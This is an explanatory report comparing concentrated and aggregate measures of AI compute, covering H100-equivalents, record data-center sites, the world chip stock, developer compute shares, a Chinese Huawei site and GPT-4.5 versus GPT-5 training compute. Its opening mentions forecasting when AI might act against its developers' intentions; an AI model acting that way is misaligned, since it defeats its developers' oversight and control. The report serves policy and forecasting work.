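# Largest Training Cluster or Total Compute: Which Better Measures AI Risk

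## What the two kinds of measure count

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that chips do to train and run an AI system. Developers have made AI more capable largely by using more of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Forecasters project the growth of compute to estimate when AI might, for example, act against its developers' intentions or be able to help someone build a biological weapon. The EU, California and New York have set compute thresholds in law.

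Concentrated measures describe one place or one job, such as the largest data center or the largest single training run. Aggregate measures add up all the chips that a company, a country or the world has. An analyst who tracks only one kind of measure can miss a change that would be plain from the other.

### Operations, chips and sites

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The amount of work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or a building full of chips is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Some papers write "FLOPS" for both, so the reader has to infer the meaning from context.

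A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second (FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures collections of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *Methodology* defines this measure as the collection's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7 chip, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e.

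The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak as the H100, so it counts as one H100e even though it has worse memory and slower links to other chips. Because of these limits, Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers achieve a smaller share of peak speed on the H800 than on the H100.

A cluster is a set of chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training job. A site is one data center campus and may hold one or more clusters. Epoch AI treats buildings less than roughly 10 km apart as a single site if they have the same hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues note in *GPU Clusters* that some large collections of chips could not host a big training run efficiently, because their owners built them without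 the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. The installed stock is the widest count and includes every AI chip in operation in a company, a country or the world.

### From chips to the size of a run

A training run is the computation that produces one model. Each chip works through a slice of the data and then shares its results with all the others, so that they can update the model together. A slow connection anywhere leaves the rest idle, as Microsoft explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, its account of two linked data centers. That is one reason why clusters fall well short of their peak speed, and why the size of a run has four factors:

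total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, in Georgia, for example, could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ effective FLOP/s, which is the speed after losses from waiting and other overhead. The estimate assumes 8-bit training at 30 percent of peak, which implies a peak of 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 505,000 H100 equivalents. At that effective speed, a hundred days of training (8.64 million seconds) would yield about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would run at half the speed, so a hundred days at the same share of peak would yield 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

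A developer can trade any factor against the others:

| Case | H100e | Share of 8-bit peak | Days | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 505,000 | 30% | 100 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| A tenth of the chips for ten times as long | 50,500 | 30% | 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Atlanta from October 2025 | 388,000 | 30% | 100 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Fairwater Atlanta from June 2026 | 769,000 | 30% | 100 | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
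| The June 2026 site at half the efficiency | 769,000 | 15% | 100 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, a page from July 2026, gives the dated chip counts. They suggest that 3 × 10²⁰ was slightly too high for the site in late 2025, when Microsoft had only half of it running, and is too low now. The share of peak is the least certain of the four numbers. Denain and Wu allow for 15 to 35 percent in the main phase of training, and for less in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Because of this uncertainty, an outsider who knows the exact chip count can still misjudge a run's total compute by a factor of two.

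A thousand-day run makes little commercial sense, since its chips and methods would be nearly three years old by the end. It still matters for rules, because a limit on cluster size could miss it, while a limit on total FLOP would cover both of the 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP runs in the table.

### How site, run and stock come apart

The hundred-day figure assumes that Fairwater Atlanta's operator gives the whole site to one job, which it doesn't have to do. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the same chips, at 16-bit precision, could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The operator could also use all of them for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work.

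Colossus 1 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in the world in late 2024 by Epoch AI's list, shifted from training models to serving users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take over the site's entire capacity, more than 220,000 chips, and that this would directly improve service for its subscribers. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceXAI, his AI company and the site's owner, had already moved its own training to a newer site, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. An analyst counting chips from satellite photographs would have found the same number before and after the shift.

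A training run can also use more than one site. Microsoft has connected Fairwater Atlanta to a sister campus in Wisconsin with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that both can work on one training job, and it plans to add more campuses. It says it is spreading out because of the supply of land and electricity. When sites are linked this way, the size of the largest site understates the size of the largest possible run.

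The stock is far larger than either. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), buyers had taken delivery of roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were in operation. Fairwater Atlanta therefore held only 2 or 3 percent of the working total. Much of the rest had little to do with the most advanced models. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply between them, and other chips ran systems such as those that choose posts for social media feeds.

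Counting chips by owner can give a poor idea of how much compute a developer has, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Google rents out much of what it owns. Developers use some of their compute for inference and the rest, called R&D compute, for experiments and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two.

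### Several sites or many owners

Microsoft's linked campuses are an example of multi-site training, in which one operator trains one model across several distant data centers. In decentralized training, by contrast, many separate owners pool their machines over the public internet to train a model together. Both benefit from low-communication methods, which let groups of chips run many training steps before exchanging updates and can cut these exchanges by a factor of up to 500.

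Writers often don't distinguish the two. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both the giant companies' linked campuses and the internet pools. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue for separate words and call the one-operator kind "distributed". Their examples of the two kinds are GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers, and INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents. Under their strict definition, decentralized training has no central coordinator, and they say no project has yet met that condition.

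Which measure fails depends on whether training is multi-site or decentralized. In multi-site training, the chips are still in a few very large buildings and one company is responsible for them, so an observer can work out the size of the run that company could do by adding up its connected sites. A decentralized run uses chips scattered across the rest of the stock, so there may be no large building to find, and a regulator has no single operator to order to stop. Pools of chips connected over the internet remain far smaller than the leading companies' clusters, so for now multi-site training matters more for the most capable models.

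### Four routes from compute to risk

More compute can mean more danger for several reasons, and each reason calls for its own count.

The most familiar source of risk is the ability of the best single model. A model that can design a pathogen is a hazard even if only one company has it, so the measure to watch is the largest training run. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how closely ability tracks compute. They used a regression on the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression estimated how much of each score was due to training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and whatever was particular to the model. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Meta's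 Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best at the end of the period. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

The connection is much weaker away from the top. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in score, and the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest fixed score fell 50-fold over the period. The largest run is therefore a good guide to how capable the best model is, at least on a test of this sort, but it poorly indicates how little compute someone else needs to reach a level of ability that is already dangerous.

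How many copies of a model can work at once is a separate matter, which depends on the stock of chips available for inference. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and a developer that has trained a model once can run it on every chip it can rent. A million automated hackers working in parallel would be a different kind of problem from the nuisance of one. The developer's own capacity is the limit unless it publishes the model or someone steals it, in which case other people's chips count too.

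An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at the same time. The calculation starts from the chips' memory. H100e would have been a poor basis for it because capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Tracking only FLOP/s would therefore underestimate the growth in the number of copies that can run at once.

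Compute also sets the pace of research, because researchers with more of it can try more ideas. The useful measure here is the part of a developer's total compute that goes to R&D, and the largest run is only a small part of that. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. They found shares of 12 and 23 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

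The number of actors who can build a dangerous model also matters, because governments can bargain with three companies more easily than with three hundred. Access to hardware has largely decided who could build leading language models, and the first groups to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 either had a great deal of compute or had grants from those who did, as Sastry and colleagues point out. A single total doesn't show how many actors are capable, since 20 million H100e might belong to two owners or to two thousand. Counting them requires knowing how many own, or could rent, enough chips for a training run of a given size. The size needed for a dangerous model also shrinks as methods improve, so the number of capable actors can rise even if nobody buys more chips.

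### Why regulators chose compute

Regulating compute has practical attractions, despite the many gaps between chips and harm. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public, and nobody has a good way to measure people's skill. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four advantages that follow: an inspector can detect a large cluster by its size and power use, a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, anybody can count them, and very few firms make them. When they wrote, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip; one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips; and one Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that TSMC depended on. Sastry and colleagues also call training compute only a high-level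 proxy for what a model can do, and warn that small specialized models may be dangerous even with very little training compute.

Regulators can measure hardware by its speed, in FLOP/s, or a model by the total FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI estimates how much hardware a site has from permits and satellite photographs of cooling equipment, though it often cannot tell which company is using the chips. The total FLOP in a training run can't be observed this way, so a government has to get the figure from the developer or the cloud company that rented out the chips, or estimate it.

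## The largest data center and the world's stock of AI chips, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can estimate reasonably well the computing speed of the largest data center and the combined speed of all the world's AI chips. Both roughly tripled each year between 2024 and 2026, so a forecaster with only one figure would have formed much the same view of how fast AI hardware was growing. Building plans for 2027 suggest that the two could grow at different rates for a while. Neither figure helps much in judging which developer or country has the most compute.

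### The record for a single site

The series begins with Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) built inside a former Electrolux building in Memphis. Construction began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and by early September the site had 100,000 H100e running. Five sites have held the record since.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | Chip owner | User at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
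| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta | Meta |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
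| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

The capacities up to May 2026 come from a June analysis by Epoch AI, which later raised its figure for Fairwater Atlanta to 388,000. Those for Colossus 2 come from *Colossus 2* and the current ranking, both by Epoch AI.

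Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the record up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months. The curve rests on about ten data points, each with some error, so Epoch AI refitted it a thousand times with the sizes and dates varied at random. In 90 percent of the refits, growth fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The central estimate has held up well since. Extended to December 2026, the curve reaches about 1.5 million H100e, almost exactly the size of Colossus 2.

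Which site is largest depends on the unit. In early November 2026, New Carlisle led in electrical power, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) against 946 MW at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. But it had about a quarter less computing speed than Colossus 2, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. The power record, which doubles every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, has grown more slowly than the computing record because each generation of chips does more arithmetic with the same electricity.

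The ranking also depends on whether neighboring campuses count as one site. The research firm SemiAnalysis groups Google's campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and around Columbus, Ohio, and these two groups top its list, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Epoch AI counts the campuses separately, and no Google site has led its ranking since September 2024, when Colossus 1 overtook a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska.

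### Reading capacity from the roof

AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually has to stand outside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI looks for rectangular units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then uses features such as the number and diameter of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove. For example, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow given in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity.

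Cooling capacity, less an allowance for heat from other equipment, gives the power available for computing. Dividing this by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips, and multiplying that number by each chip's peak speed relative to an H100 gives H100e. The type of chip is usually the least certain input. Unless the company has disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

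Estimating the size of Colossus 2 takes less guesswork because SpaceX described it in the filing for its stock market listing. The first stage had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Each provides about 2.5 H100e of computing power, for a total of about 278,000 H100e. SpaceX then added another 110,000 processors of a newer type, and at least 220,000 more by June 2026, bringing the site's total to 1.11 million H100e. The filing describes the first two stages as separate clusters, and three companies use the site, so even the largest training job there may have used far less than its full capacity.

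Estimates are more error-prone for sites without such disclosures. Epoch AI thinks that, four times out of five, its figure for a record-holding site is within a factor of 1.3 of the true value and its date is within three months. It has made larger mistakes. At Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, it first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips.

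### From chips sold to chips at work

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from sales rather than photographs, because too many of the chips are in places nobody has examined. It estimates that the 99 sites it covers hold 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI chips ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025), divides it among chip types using executives' comments to investors, and uses prices to convert each type's revenue into a number of chips.

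This method produced the estimate of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total of a year earlier. The working stock was smaller because chips take time to go into service. Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, so it may book a sale before the data center's operator receives the machines, and the operator then needs time to install them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

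In a slow-growing industry, a delay of a few months would hardly affect the total. Sales of AI chips grow so fast, however, that the most recent quarter is always a large part of everything ever sold. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip designer | H100e shipped, October to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 |
| Google | 976,000 |
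| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |
| Total | 4,515,000 |

If chips take one quarter to go into service, none of these 4.5 million were running at the end of the year, and the working stock was about 16 million. If they take two quarters, the previous quarter's shipments were not running either, and the working stock was about 12 million. Assuming the longer lag therefore lowers the estimate by about 25%, even with the same sales figures.

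### How closely the two series agree

At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e, or 2.4 percent of all the compute sold. Its share of the working stock was 2.9 percent assuming the shorter lag and 3.9 percent assuming the longer one.

The growth rates matter more for forecasting than the shares do, and here the two measures were close.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
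| Largest site, H100e | 100,000 | 470,000 | 4.7-fold |
| Largest site on the fitted curve | 150,000 | 490,000 | 3.3-fold |
| All AI chips sold, H100e | about 6.7 million | about 20 million | 3-fold |

The 4.7-fold jump in the first row depends heavily on when the year starts, because Colossus 1 doubled in size just seven weeks later. The fitted curve smooths out these effects of timing, so it is the better comparison with the stock of chips.

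The stock also grew 3.3-fold a year over a longer period, according to a trend that Emberson fitted to quarterly sales from 2022 onward in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. The trend includes the rush for chips in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In more recent work, Epoch AI treats 2023 separately and finds that the compute added each quarter grew about 6-fold that year and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the total sold would rise from 20 million to about 53 million during 2026, or 2.7-fold. The largest site grew 3.1-fold between December 2025 and December 2026. The difference between 2.7-fold and 3.1-fold is well within the uncertainty of either series.

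In June 2026, Epoch AI's table of planned sites gave a stronger reason to expect the two measures to diverge. It showed Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100e around the start of July, then nothing much larger until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight campus would reach 2 million. Around the turn of 2028, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion would raise the record to 3.5 and 3.7 million, bringing it back toward the old trend.

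The second half of 2026 didn't follow the table. Colossus 2 kept growing and passed 1.4 million. New Carlisle reached 818,000 in October, four months late, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Prometheus was expected to have a million by October but had only 770,000 in December. The record stayed on trend because one owner built more than Epoch AI had expected, even though two others fell behind. There are so few sites near the top that a single company's building schedule can shift the whole series.

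A slowdown in 2027 is still likely on current plans. In August, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.8 million H100e in February 2027. If Goodnight then opens on the date in the June table, the record will rise by a little over a third between December 2026 and October 2027, while a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would more than double. The later return to trend also looks less certain now, because in October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

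The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing during such a pause in the record, because chip supply does not limit the largest site. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than Colossus 2 holds. A bigger site needs a great deal of money and electricity in one place. At Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with Colossus 2's present power costs about $47 billion. An owner who can't get that much power at one location can put the same chips in several smaller buildings, which adds to the stock without raising the record.

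### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google is the clearest example of the gaps in the site record. It owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. Its largest site in Epoch AI's June table had only about 210,000. The eleven Google sites the table shows operating at that time had less than a million in total, so most of Google's chips were in places Epoch AI had not yet counted.

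The hyperscalers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI uses these disclosures to divide Nvidia's sales among buyers.

The developers of the most advanced models are a different list, because some of them own almost nothing and others are divisions of companies that need chips for much else. Epoch AI estimated how much each of the five leading developers was using in December 2025, for research, training and serving users together:

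| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on rented compute in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e, 6 percent below the power-based figure. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. A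 competitor's estimate may well be biased, and this one fits poorly with reports that Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on compute that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for a different reason. Outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among AI research, advertising systems and, at Google, outside customers. It is also sometimes unclear which chips to count as a lab's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and including those chips could add up to about 25 percent to OpenAI's total.

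SpaceXAI came last of the five, although it had built Colossus 1 and now owns the largest site in the world. Its compute was in a few very large buildings, while its rivals' was spread over many. An analyst can't work out a developer's total from its biggest site, because the ratio between the two varies. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's total was about 2.5 times the capacity of New Carlisle. OpenAI's was about 4.5 times that of Fairwater Atlanta, which it shared with Microsoft, and DeepMind's was 7.5 times that of Google's largest tracked site.

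A lease can also quickly change how much compute a developer has, but the change appears only when compute is counted by user. In May 2026, SpaceXAI leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, transferring the use of about 276,000 H100e. That was equal to 45 percent of what SpaceXAI had been using in December and 23 percent of what Anthropic had. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025.

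### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 percent of the working stock if chips take one quarter to go into service, and 51 percent if they take two. This is broadly in line with Epoch AI's judgment that the five probably used less than half. Besides social media feeds, the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open models that anyone can download, and systems for fields such as biology and robotics.

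Leading developers have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world's stock of AI chips has grown because they hold only part of that stock. OpenAI's computing power rose about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. A company can keep growing faster than the stock as long as it can outbid other users for new chips or take over chips they were using. This can't continue forever, because its share cannot exceed 100 percent.

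Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a simple calculation. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and that they quadruple it each year while the stock triples. Their share then grows by a third annually:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share reaches about 40 percent after two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the more recent sales figures, the share grows 60 percent a year and reaches 80 percent in about three years. If the other leading developers are expanding as quickly, the share can't keep growing at these rates for as long.

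From then on, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's chip production. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective annually, so the amount of new compute they can buy slightly more than doubles each year. To keep the leading developers' compute quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

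Events in early 2026 supported the first half of the argument. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Prices for renting AI chips rose about 30 percent, as one would expect if the two companies were bidding chips away from others.

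The date when the largest data center can no longer increase its share of the world's AI chips is much less certain. The starting share depends on the installation lag, and the practical ceiling is below 100 percent because companies such as Meta have little reason to give up the chips they use to select advertisements. Reaching that ceiling wouldn't stop progress. The stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and developers could still improve their methods without more hardware.

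The world's stock of AI chips is currently growing more slowly than the leading developers' compute, so a count of the compute each developer uses is a better guide for forecasters. Once these developers hold most of the chips, the growth of the stock will limit the growth of their compute.

### What one Chinese site reveals

Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, so analysts have more reason to judge China's AI compute from its visible buildings. The Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, owned by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it with high-resolution satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

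The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. In the other two zones they found four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. They looked for water vapor above the towers and for the colored smears that fans leave in images when they turn during the exposure, and concluded that three of the buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the first started up in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026, and projects that the fourth will start up in late December.

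Cottier and Bye then assumed that the three buildings were filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910B chips. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2 had 14 times Horinger's computing speed in November, and after its latest expansion it has 18 times as much. Horinger's 170 MW was 18 percent of Colossus 2's power in November, but its computing speed was only 7 percent of Colossus 2's, because Huawei's chips need far more energy for the same work. Comparing megawatts would therefore overstate the computing capacity of a country that has plenty of power and inefficient chips.

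The site is most useful as evidence about Huawei's supply. By August it had received about 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, a far larger share than any American site has of Nvidia's output. Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100e, or less than half the compute of Colossus 2. Sales figures also suggest scarcity, even without photographs, since Huawei shipped 4.5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025.

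The shortage may last, since a separate study by Epoch AI found that Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as China can make, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

It is less clear whether Horinger is typical of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye think only two others, including Huawei's campus at Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed it. But on November 6, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000 after revising its view of which chips the site held. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. In June, Epoch AI's table had listed an Alibaba site at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e, well above Horinger.

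Horinger is a poor guide to China's total, because Huawei's chips are only part of it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Even Huawei's campus at Wuhu appears to hold about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

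If the United States let China buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own industry, including Huawei, could produce before 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the purchase would provide about 37 times as much computing power as Horinger, but overhead images of Horinger would not show the increase.

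Even a reliable total would not show what the chips were used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot find this out unless the companies that sell or rent out compute must check who their customers are.

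## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the link between the largest training run and the best model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-number GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, on this pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

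A forecaster who expected the best model to come from the largest training run would have been wrong in this case. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so tracking it would not have helped the forecaster predict a smaller run.

### How large the two runs were

Outsiders have to estimate the size of both runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate to estimate that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It thought the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. If the chips achieved 30 percent of their 16-bit peak, the low estimates of cluster size and duration give 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the high estimates give 4.2 × 10²⁶.

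Some of the chips may have been outside Goodyear. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 and that "we had to go to multicluster training" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). If some of those clusters were at other sites, the run was larger than the Goodyear estimate implies.

Other methods give very different answers:

| Basis of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Total FLOP |
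|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips and duration, at 30% of 16-bit peak | 0.9 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten times the compute of GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Figure used by Mertens and colleagues | 40 × 10²⁶ |

The lowest figure comes from a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI compiled in 2025. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating score to training compute in models of known size, then used the curve to estimate the compute that would explain the new model's score. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as 5. The highest figure appears to rest on a website's guesses about the model's size and training data, which Mertens and colleagues used for large proprietary models because they knew of no other source. The estimates based on hardware and on a tenfold step up from GPT-4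 agree, so about 2 × 10²⁶ is the most plausible value.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but gives no FLOP figure for it. It notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 followed that pattern, it used less than about 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the low end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. The gap would almost disappear if the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 were right, but that estimate is weaker evidence.

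### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers follow pretraining with post-training, which shapes the model for the work they want it to do. Until 2024, most spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, OpenAI and others found ways to use reinforcement learning much more effectively in post-training. The model attempts problems, often ones that a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before answering.

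Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. As a rough illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With these methods, a developer could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

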